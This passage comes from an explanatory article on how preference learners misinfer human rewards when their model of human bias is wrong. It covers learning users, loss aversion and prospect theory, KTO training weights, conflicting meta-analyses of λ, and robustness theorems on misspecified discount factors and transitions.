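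The error can also go the other way. Suppose Nora is carrying a camera and pays $8 for a shuttle to protect it. At a risk of 10%, she must value the camera at $80 or more. The learner models her as perceiving a risk of only 1.2%, so it infers that the camera is worth at least $656 to her. It may then spend far too much of her money protecting the camera.

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, which lets a learner apply a bias it inferred in one task to another. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Nora's case is harder, because the track is the same and only her experience has changed. A learner could avoid the error by modelling how her rides and falls shaped her belief. But it would need a record of them, and she may also have learned about the track from other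 people.

### When the person is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes only that a beginner's mistakes become less important over time, without specifying which mistakes the beginner makes. In one example, a service recommends films to someone who is still finding out which films they like. The person experiences how good each film is, but the preference learner sees only what the person watches.

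They study two assumptions about how people improve. The weaker one is that the person has "no regret", meaning the total reward they lose by not always choosing the best action grows more slowly than the number of choices. If the total loss after T choices is at most √T, for example, the average loss per choice is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

A preference learner can then do well simply by assuming that the person's last choice is the best action. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an assistant that copies this choice loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. With several situations, the assistant copies the person's last choice in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

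But the learner cannot work out how much the person likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers has no regret whether they find comedies almost as good or hate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with any method, the learner's error about the full reward function may stay just as large however long it observes the person. If thrillers become unavailable, the learner may have no basis for choosing what to suggest instead.

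The learner can infer more under the stronger assumption that the person chooses by noisy rationality, using estimated rewards that approach the true ones over time. Such a person keeps trying every kind of film occasionally, and how often they choose each kind shows how much they like it. The learner counts the choices and takes the logarithms of their ratios. If β is 1 and the person has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, it estimates that thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than comedies and ln(60/10) = 1.79 more than documentaries.

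The person's early experiments distort these counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the person's estimates grows no faster than √T, the total error in the learner's estimates grows roughly like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The learner's average error therefore shrinks towards zero. They prove a similar result for people who move between situations, with more weight on the ones visited often.

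These guarantees hold only once the person has tried every option at least once, which may never happen in a large film library, and they are weak when the person rarely chooses some options. The method also requires the right value of β. If the true value is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it will estimate every difference in reward at twice its true size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real people don't fit the model of noisy rationality exactly, and they leave modelling people with more realistic limits to future work.

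They also leave open whether their results hold when rewards are random, as they are for someone learning about accidents. Random outcomes can stop a person from learning at all. With a 5% risk, one new rider in 20 falls on the first ride. Some of those who fall will overrate the danger and never return, so they won't find out that the track is safer than they think. A preference learner that assumes people's mistakes fade with time would treat their avoidance as an informed choice.

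## Loss aversion or an effect of how the question was asked

Many people would refuse a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, although it would gain them $25 on average. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. If that is a mistake, an assistant could help by accepting such bets for them. But people may also refuse because losing the money would cause them further trouble, or because of how the question was asked.

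### Prospect theory's value function

The standard model of loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth it leaves them with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss of x dollars as

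v(x) = x^α if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α if x is negative

The number λ measures loss aversion, and at λ = 1 a loss counts as much as an equal gain. An exponent α below 1 means that each further dollar matters less than the one before. The theory also includes a weighting function, by which people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers for 25 graduate students, who each received $25 regardless of their choices. The median λ was 2.25 and the median exponent was 0.88. With these values, winning $100 is worth 58 and losing $100 is worth −129.

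Some questions asked how large a prize would make up for an even chance of a loss. The median answer was $61 for a loss of $25 and $202 for a loss of $100. Ordinary caution about risk might explain these answers, so Tversky and Kahneman also compared bets with and without losses. Students wanted the possible prize to rise by $151 if the possible loss grew from $50 to $125. When the researchers added $150 to each of the sums they had set, so that the worst outcome fell from a gain of $100 to a gain of $25, the students wanted only $101 more. The worst outcome fell by $75 in both cases, but the drop mattered more to the students when it involved a loss.

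The λ of 2.25 is one parameter in Tversky and Kahneman's fitted model. If values were linear and people used the true probabilities, the $202 answer would put λ at 2.02. Their median estimates together imply that a person would need about $274 rather than $202. A designer who combines λ = 2.25 with linear values is therefore using a different model from theirs.

### Loss aversion as something to subtract

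In a preference learner, loss aversion can be part of the behavioural model. Chan and colleagues simulated loss-averse people by changing the Bellman update, the formula by which a planner works out the value V of a situation s from the situations s′ that may follow:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (f(r) + γV(s′))

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. A rational planner uses r itself, while the loss-averse planner uses f(r), which is log(1 + r) for a gain and −c × log(1 + |r|) for a loss, so a larger c makes the person more loss averse. The logarithm also shrinks large rewards, so the simulated person isn't rational even at c = 1. For example, they would take a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 5 on average.

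A learner that knows f can work backwards from the choices to r, which removes the loss aversion. If someone refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing an old watch, a learner that assumes linear values and no bias infers that the watch is worth more than $150 to them. With λ = 2.25, it infers only that the watch is worth more than 150/2.25 = $67. If loss aversion did not affect the choice, an assistant with the second estimate might sell the watch for $100 when the owner would rather have kept it. Leaving out a real bias is also risky, since Chan and colleagues found that it can be worse than making no inference.

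*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) infers the shape of the value function from behaviour. It uses a modified version of prospect theory's curve because the original's slope becomes infinite at the reference point, which makes the calculations difficult.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses prospect theory to help robots predict what people will do. The robot is given the rewards and probabilities, so it doesn't have to infer what the person wants. In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average.

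Ten people did this task in the laboratory, and they built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted the unstable tower and often got in the way by reaching for the wrong cup. People finished faster with a robot that used the prospect-theory model. Kwon and colleagues had encouraged participants to earn as many points as possible, so they call the stable tower suboptimal. But it earned only one point less on average, and some people may have thought it reasonable to give up a point for a tower that would stay up. The label did no harm here because the robot helped people build the tower they had chosen, but an assistant that used the same model to correct their choices would have built the unstable one.

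Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most people said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red. The fitted model attributes this to drivers overestimating both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But the calculation that makes stopping suboptimal includes only the two fines, and drivers may also have cared about causing a crash or breaking the law.

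### Loss aversion as part of the goal

Developers have also used prospect theory to train language models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Earlier methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) need pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred.

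KTO starts with a reference model and measures how much more probable training has made an answer y to a prompt x:

r = log(probability of y under the new model / probability of y under the reference model)

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the new model gives. The value of an answer is then

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if people liked it

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if they disliked it

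where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Training raises the average value, so it makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. The function σ replaces the power x^α, which made training numerically unstable, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, raising r from 0 to 20 for a liked answer increases its value from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising r from 20 to 40 adds only another 0.10, so training puts less effort into answers that it has already made much more probable.

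Loss aversion would mean setting λ_U, the weight on disliked answers, higher than λ_D. But Ethayarajh and colleagues set both to 1 by default. They found that training usually works best when

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of liked answers) / (λ_U × number of disliked answers) ≤ 1.5

With one liked answer for every ten disliked ones, for instance, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. Liked answers then have at least as much total weight as disliked ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this works because most tests reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. They think extra weight on disliked answers may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

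They also tried different weights on one model. Halving λ_D, so that disliked answers counted twice as much as liked ones, lowered its score on a maths test from 53.5 to 47.0 and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D instead lowered the scores to 43.0 and 45.3. Its score on a coding test rose slightly in both cases.

Loss aversion doesn't explain why KTO works. With equal weights, KTO scored 53.5 on the maths test and DPO scored 40.0. The curve mattered much more for the reasoning tasks, where replacing it with a straight line reduced the score to 6.1.

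Later descriptions of KTO don't always make this clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the method by saying that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but lists equal weights as the default. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that KTO allows unequal weights but that its developers used equal ones in their evaluation.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO and another common training method, PPO-Clip, belong to a family they call human-aware losses. *Humanline* (2025) describes this work as proof that the common methods all contain a prospect-theory model of utility, and proposes adding the theory's distorted probabilities. But a method in this family needs a reference point and a value that never falls as r rises, and it doesn't have to give losses extra weight. The proof is therefore weak evidence that these methods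 succeed by imitating loss aversion.

### Why the two uses conflict

Chan and colleagues use the curve to describe how people's choices depart from what they want, which makes loss aversion a mistake whose effect a learner should remove. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the curve to describe how good or bad an answer is for a person, which makes loss aversion part of what people want, so training should raise the value the curve gives.

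The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a change to a chatbot would turn 15 in every 1,000 mediocre answers into good ones and 10 into bad ones. If a bad answer is as harmful as a good one is helpful, the change is an improvement. If a bad answer counts 2.25 times as much, the 10 bad answers are equivalent to losing 22.5 good ones, which is more than the 15 gained, and the developers should reject the change. Developers relying on a learner that treats the extra weight as a bias would accept it.

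Neither approach is right in every case. If people fear a loss more than it will affect them, an assistant could reasonably discount the fear. But a wrong answer about medicine may do far more harm than a right one does good, so a person who gives wrong answers extra weight is not making a mistake.

### Does λ depend on the method?

The case for subtracting loss aversion is weaker if asking the question differently would have made it disappear. Much of the dispute has been about the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more money for something they own than they would pay to get it. Many economists attribute this effect to loss aversion, because a seller loses the item while a buyer gains it.

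In 2005 the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that people in these experiments may have misunderstood the task. When they trained participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous, the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. In 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lotteries, even though participants had received the same training. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

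Collins (2019) adds in *The case against loss aversion* that inertia could also produce the endowment effect. Someone may keep a mug because trading it seems like too much bother, even if losing it would hardly upset them.

People's choices between bets also vary with the design of the experiment. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev) lists six features that make people more likely to appear loss averse. These include high stakes, presenting the safe option as the status quo, and asking a long series of questions without telling people how their bets turned out. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) cites a review of 24 studies that offered even chances of winning or losing the same amount. Only four found loss-averse choices.

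Whether people appear loss averse may also depend on the range of bets they see. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart offered people even-chance bets and varied the largest gain and the largest loss. When gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, people appeared loss averse. When gains and losses had the same range, the loss aversion disappeared, and when losses had the larger range, it reversed.

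They had predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have recently seen. A $10 gain is larger than half the gains in a range from $0 to $20, but larger than only a quarter of those in a range from $0 to $40. If losses go up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss therefore seems larger than a $10 gain.

Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different bets in each group. Any systematic departure from prospect theory in people's choices can distort λ differently for each set of bets. When André and de Langhe used only the bets that every group had seen, they found no significant difference in λ.

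In their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek and Stewart accept that their comparison of λ was flawed, but they show that the groups still differed greatly in how often they accepted the same bets. The range of amounts changed people's choices, though the experiment can't show that it changed their loss aversion.

A general reluctance to bet can look like loss aversion. Someone may refuse any bet that gains them less than $10 on average because it isn't worth the bother. They would turn down an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, which gains $5 on average. A person with linear values and λ = 2.25 would turn it down too. If both sums were ten times as large, the first person would accept and the loss-averse person would still refuse. A learner that is given only small bets cannot tell these two people apart.

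Walasek and Stewart also question whether λ measures anything stable about a person. They randomly split an earlier set of risky choices in half and estimated each person's λ separately from each half. People with a middling λ in one half could be among the most or the least loss averse in the other. Random variation in people's answers explained only part of this. The rest arose because the two halves contained different bets, although both were drawn from the same set.

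Measuring attention would not solve the problem, because close attention to a possible loss is poor evidence that a person will give it extra weight. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe an experiment in which 94% of 166 people spent longer looking at information about losses than about gains, but only about 40% were loss averse in their choices.

People can appear loss averse even when they can't lose anything. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value risk-free payments that were split into parts to look like lotteries. For example, a person might receive a known fraction of the total in a set of boxes. People made much the same errors as they did with real lotteries, including apparent loss aversion. Oprea concluded that these patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth. Enke and colleagues gave a similar explanation for hyperbolic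 discounting.

Daniel Banki and colleagues replied that many participants had misunderstood the instructions. They argued that participants who had answered the comprehension questions correctly mostly valued the riskless payments accurately but still showed the usual patterns for lotteries. If Oprea is right, an assistant can help people by doing the arithmetic for them, but if the critics are right, some people will still refuse the bet after they understand it.

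### Two averages

Two meta-analyses reached very different averages, even though combining many studies should reduce the influence of any one method. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, examined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Stewart found a mean of 1.31 in the 2018 draft of their meta-analysis, which they published in 2024.

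One reason is that they studied different evidence. Brown and colleagues included laboratory experiments, surveys, stock prices and television game shows. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used 19 estimates from 17 articles. All the estimates came from published experiments in which people chose among bets with both gains and losses, and for which the original data were available.

They also calculated λ differently. Brown and colleagues mostly took each article's own estimate, although the articles used different formulas for the value of money. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted the same version of prospect theory to the original choices from each study. Their estimates therefore depend less on each research team's choice of model, but come from a much narrower set of studies.

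A few very loss-averse people can also raise an average. In their 2021 working paper, Brown, Imai and colleagues compare 85 cases that report both the mean and the median of participants' λ. The means average 3.47 and the medians average 1.71. The meta-analysis reduces this effect by giving less weight to imprecise estimates. But a designer who copies the mean from one experiment may use a λ that is far too high for most people.

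The interval from 1.820 to 2.102 describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of loss aversion a learner should expect. In the working paper's model, the standard deviation between articles is about 0.74, so about 95% of articles would have a true λ between 0.9 and 3.8. Individual people differ even more.

The choice of average affects how a learner interprets the bet at the start of this section. With linear values, a person refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 if λ is above 1.5. A learner that sets λ to 1.955 attributes the refusal to loss aversion, while one that sets it to 1.31 predicts that the person will accept, so it has to attribute the refusal to noise or another cause.

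### The missed rent

Even a large and stable λ would not show that a person is making a mistake. A loss can hurt more than an equal gain helps simply because the person is poor. Lejarraga and Hertwig illustrate this with a man whose utility is the square root of his total wealth. If he has €1,000, losing €100 lowers his utility 1.05 times as much as gaining €100 raises it. If he has only €100, the ratio is 2.4.

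This difference in wealth changes whether he should accept a bet with an even chance of winning €150 or losing €100. With €1,000, accepting raises his expected utility from 31.62 to 31.96. With €100, accepting lowers it from 10 to 7.91. His preferences are the same in both cases, but a learner that ignores his wealth would find him loss averse only when he is poor.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that effects of this kind were far too small to explain the asymmetry they measured. That is a good reply when a person's wealth is large compared with the stakes, as it usually is for bets of $25 or $50, but a weaker one for someone who has little cash and bills to pay.

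Consider a woman who has just enough money for this month's rent. If she loses $100, she will miss the payment, and the late fees and other consequences will cost her a further $300. The bet is therefore worth

0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × ($100 + $300) = −$125

to her, and she refuses it. A learner with linear values and λ = 2.25, which knows nothing about the rent, calculates the value of the bet as she supposedly perceives it:

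0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × $100 = −$37.50

The learner correctly predicts that she will refuse. It then removes the supposed bias and calculates that the bet would gain her $25 on average. An assistant that accepts for her in this situation will cost her $125 on average each time. As with the unreliable acquaintance's offers, each further refusal will seem to confirm the learner's model.

Any extra cost above $50, not just one as high as $300, makes the bet a bad one for her, so an overdraft fee of $60 would be enough. Kahneman and Tversky recognised this kind of case in 1979, when they wrote that a person's aversion to losses may increase sharply near a loss that would force them to sell their house, and that choices about money therefore don't always show a pure attitude to money.

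Need can also make people take more risks. In another of Lejarraga and Hertwig's examples, someone who needs €10,000 for urgent medical treatment prefers a 10% chance of €10,000 to a sure €2,000. The sure payment is twice the gamble's average payout, but it won't pay for the treatment. An assistant that corrected this choice would take away the person's only chance of getting treated.

A learner could test the rent explanation by checking whether the woman accepts the same bet after payday, once her savings cover the rent. If she does, a fixed λ of 2.25 was a poor explanation for her earlier refusal. If she still refuses, loss aversion becomes more probable, although she may have other bills or dislike gambling. An assistant could also ask her what would happen if she lost the $100.

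### Moving λ from one interface to another

An estimate that works well in one app can cause errors in another. Suppose Tom uses an app that offers even-chance bets with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. As in decision by sampling, he judges each amount by its place in the range he has seen. A $20 gain and a $10 loss are both halfway up their ranges, so they seem equally important to him. He accepts a bet only if the gain is more than twice the loss, so a learner that assumes linear values estimates λ = 2.

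A second app offers gains and losses that both go up to $20, and Tom accepts whenever the gain is larger than the loss. He takes an even chance of winning $12 or losing a voucher, so the voucher is worth less than $12 to him. But a learner that still uses λ = 2 estimates that it is worth less than $6. If its true value to him is $10, an assistant that sells it for $7 leaves him $3 worse off.

Applying a λ learned in the second app to choices in the first also causes errors. A learner that watched Tom only in the second app would estimate λ = 1. If Tom then refuses, in the first app, an even chance of winning $18 or losing the same voucher, the learner will infer that the voucher is worth more than $18 to him. An assistant using that estimate would turn down a $15 offer for the voucher that Tom would have been glad to accept.

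The cup-stacking task shows how badly published estimates can transfer. Nobody could lose points in that task, so λ played no part, but the exponent and the probability weights still affect the prediction. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values, a 20% chance of 105 points is worth 15.7 and a sure 20 points is worth 14.0. A robot using these values would have predicted that most people would build the unstable tower, but most people built the stable one. Kwon and colleagues avoided this error by fitting their model to the choices people made in the task itself.

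## How far a wrong bias model distorts the inferred rewards

In the examples so far, a wrong bias model cost someone $12 on an unreliable promise or $3 on a voucher. To learn how large such errors can get, researchers have simulated people whose true rewards they know and proved theorems about what a learner concludes from unlimited data. Some results are reassuring and others alarming, mostly because the studies make different assumptions about what people might want and measure errors differently.

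### Biased people in random worlds

This test is hard to run on real people because the experimenters would have to know what the participants want, and a bias may also affect what participants say they want. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people, creating each bias by changing one part of the Bellman update. For example, a short-sighted person applies the update only h times and so ignores everything more than h steps away. Another person values an experience by its best moment instead of its total, so the update takes a maximum where it would normally add.

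These people lived in 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could give a reward, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss:

−ln(probability the learner gives to the true reward function)

A learner that is certain of the true reward function scores 0, and one that spreads its belief evenly over all 64 reward functions scores ln 64 = 4.16. A confidently wrong learner that gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, so it would have done better to ignore the evidence.

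The learner misjudged the rewards when it treated some of the biased people as noisily rational. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom because a second reward at the top is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid such errors. In many cases, it did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better than under noisy rationality when it assumed steep discounting but the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round.

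A bias can make a person's rewards easier to infer if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all four, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 it would get by giving each function equal probability. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and the log loss fell to 0.690. In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner inferred rewards better than it did from a perfectly rational person.

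### Sensible people read as biased

These experiments show what happens when a learner overlooks a bias. Designers who build in a bias risk the opposite error, where the learner assumes that rational people are biased. Chan and colleagues did not test this case.

A more recent experiment, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), trained reward models on questions with three biased answers for every unbiased one. With a fixed noise level, the models favoured the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time on one dataset and 9–10% on another, because trusting every answer a little less still leaves the biased majority ahead. A method that adjusted β using a model of cognitive bias raised these figures to 67.6% and 49.2%. But most of the answers really were biased, so this experiment also doesn't show how the method would treat people whose unusual answers had good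 reasons.

A small example with made-up numbers can test both errors. A learner has to infer whether a concert ticket is worth $150 or $250 to someone, and initially assigns each value a 50% probability. The person chooses between $100 today and the ticket tomorrow, with β = 0.05 per dollar. A patient person counts the ticket at its full value, and a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 counts it at half. The table gives the learner's log loss after one choice, averaged over the two possible ticket values and the person's random slips. A learner that ignores the choice has a log loss of 0.69.

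| Person | Learner assumes patience | Learner assumes k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Hyperbolic discounter | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Both wrong models do worse than ignoring the choice. A patient person usually takes the ticket even if it is worth only $150 to them, and a learner that assumes k = 1 then infers that it is probably worth $250. An impatient person who values the ticket at $250 sometimes takes the cash. Under a model that assumes patience, this choice is very unlikely unless the ticket is worth only $150. If the person makes the same choice ten times, the average loss rises above 5 for both wrong models, because the learner assigns more probability to the wrong value.

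The two errors are about equally bad here, but with other numbers either could be much worse. Chan and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to model real biases, but not evidence that building in a bias is safer when designers are unsure whether people have it.

### A small model error can be harmless or disastrous

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked whether a nearly correct behavioural model guarantees nearly correct inferred rewards. Their learner describes the rewards by one or more numbers θ and picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable, rather than keeping a probability for every reward function.

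They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

ln(true probability of the action / probability under the learner's model)

over the actions the person takes. It is zero if the model is exactly right. They measure the error in the rewards by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

Their first theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of behaviour and any behavioural model, there is a possible person who could have produced that record and whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as we like, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Every action in the record is the one that person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

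The proof uses a very strange bias. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 like low numbers, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. This person's θ is near 0, but they are also strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 1, so narrow that the attraction hardly changes their behaviour overall. If the learner sees only one choice, and that choice is 1, it wrongly infers that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the learner happened to record.

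Their second theorem rules out these cases with two assumptions. One is that a single θ fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

This bound has a simple explanation when the record is long. The true θ then fits the record worse than a perfect model would, by an amount per action equal to the divergence. No θ can fit better than a perfect model, so the learner's chosen θ can fit better than the true one by at most the divergence. Log-concavity means that a θ at distance x from the learner's choice fits worse than that choice by at least (c/2)x². If the divergence is small, the true θ must therefore be close to the learner's choice.

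Because the bound is on the squared error, the error itself may shrink more slowly than the divergence. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.08 allows an error of 0.4 in θ, and reducing the divergence to 0.02 only halves the allowed error to 0.2.

c also matters, and it can be very small when people choose consistently. Suppose θ is how much better one of two options is, and β is 1. If the person picks the better option with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). If θ can be large enough for p to reach 99%, c is at most 0.0099, so the divergence is multiplied by at least 202. Someone who almost always picks the same option shows which one they prefer but not by how much, so a slightly wrong model can greatly change the estimate.

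Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations too. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become attractive again at higher values of θ. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid in which going up is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6.

### Grids, landers and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested more natural biases by simulating people crossing three grids. Each grid had lava to avoid, a goal with a reward of 3 and a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1. The simulated people strayed from their intended direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner assumed neither bias and tried to infer the goal's reward. In all three grids, when the learner's model diverged only slightly from how the people behaved, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

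The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from the behaviour of simulated players, who either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

Ten real people also played a version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the learner a series of behavioural models that mixed skilled play with the imitated human play. The more human play the model contained, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

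The human data are valuable because the researchers knew what the players were trying to do. But the learner's model always moved directly towards real human behaviour. The experiment didn't test what happens when a designer adds the wrong bias, which may move the model away from that behaviour. The learner also had only one number to infer in each task, so it had few ways to go wrong.

### A guarantee of 640

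Hong and colleagues also worked out how large the divergence can be when the only error is in the discount factor. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the person uses γ₂, they prove that

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Suppose there are four actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner assumes 0.99 and the person uses 0.95. The bound is then

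2 × 4 × 1 × 0.04 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 640

and we still have to multiply it by 2/c to get a limit on the error in the rewards. This tells us nothing, because the divergence can't get that high anyway. With a discount factor of 0.99, total rewards lie between −100 and 100, so the values of two actions differ by at most 200. From this we can work out that the divergence is never more than about 201.

If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the bound falls below 201 only when the person's actual discount factor is within about 0.003 of that. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1, the two factors would have to agree to within about 0.000001, and no one can measure a person's discount factor that precisely.

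The corresponding bound for false beliefs about what will happen is looser still. With the same four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, overlooking a 1% chance that an action leads somewhere else gives a bound of 1,600. The true error can still be small, and in the experiments it often was. But for realistic discount factors and hazards, the evidence that the error is small comes from the experiments, because the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee it.

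### Which errors noisy rationality tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner with unlimited data is certain to find a reward function equivalent to the true one. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

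A learner that assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard of finding the best policies as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation and takes every other action at least occasionally. The person's errors don't have to follow the exponential formula. For example, the learner still finds the best policies if the person picks the best of three options 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, even if one of those two is far worse than the other.

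By the stronger standard, a learner that assumes noisy rationality is robust only to a wrong noise level, β. A wrong β scales every inferred reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A learner that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error by either standard.

Neither of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities (the chances that each action leads to each next situation). The same is true of the third standard model, in which people seek reward but also get a bonus for varied behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove this for any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same when the rewards change without affecting the ranking of policies. Most natural models meet this condition.

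Skalse and Abate's framework also partly covers sensible people who are read as biased. They prove that if two models can produce exactly the same set of policies, and a learner with model A is safe with people who follow model B, then a learner with model B is safe with people who follow model A. So under that condition, if reading biased people as sensible can go wrong, reading sensible people as biased can too.

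Noisy rationality and a noisy form of hyperbolic discounting meet this condition when episodes have limited length and any reward function is possible. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, we can work backwards from the last step to choose rewards that make either kind of person follow it. By the stronger standard, noisy rationality with exponential discounting is not generally safe for hyperbolic discounters, so a learner with hyperbolic discounting built in is not generally safe for people who discount exponentially. The lemma doesn't show which error is larger. It also doesn't apply directly to Chan and colleagues' random worlds, where people have only 64 possible reward functions. They therefore follow at most 64 policies under each model, and the two sets of policies may differ.

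### Large amounts that nearly cancel

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to similar rankings of policies, although they had expected in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains of each function to the same length and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

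If the learner's discount factor differs even slightly from the person's, no one can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. The same is true if the transition probabilities differ. If we picture the scaled reward functions as arrows, a distance of 0.5 puts them 60° apart.

A loan shows how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Suppose a person with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 borrows $955,000 and repays $1,000,000 a year later. The loan is worth

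$955,000 − 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

to them. A learner that assumes 0.96 calculates that the loan costs them $5,000, so it has to invent another benefit worth more than $5,000 to explain why they took it. The discount factor is wrong by only 0.01, but this error applies to a million dollars, while the loan's true benefit is small because the two large sums nearly cancel. If the sums are large enough compared with the benefit, any error in the discount factor can reverse the learner's conclusion.

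Errors about probabilities work the same way. A bet with an even chance of winning or losing $1,000,000 is worth nothing on average, but a learner that estimates the chance of winning at 50.1% calculates its average value as $2,000.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Suppose β is 1 and one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.004, while another prefers coffee by the same amount. The first chooses tea 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%. A learner that misjudges these rates by 0.2 percentage points may confuse two people with opposite preferences.

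### Where an overlooked hazard goes

An overlooked hazard is that the learner's model can have the wrong transition probabilities. For example, someone waiting for a promised payment might not be paid, but the model leaves out that possibility.

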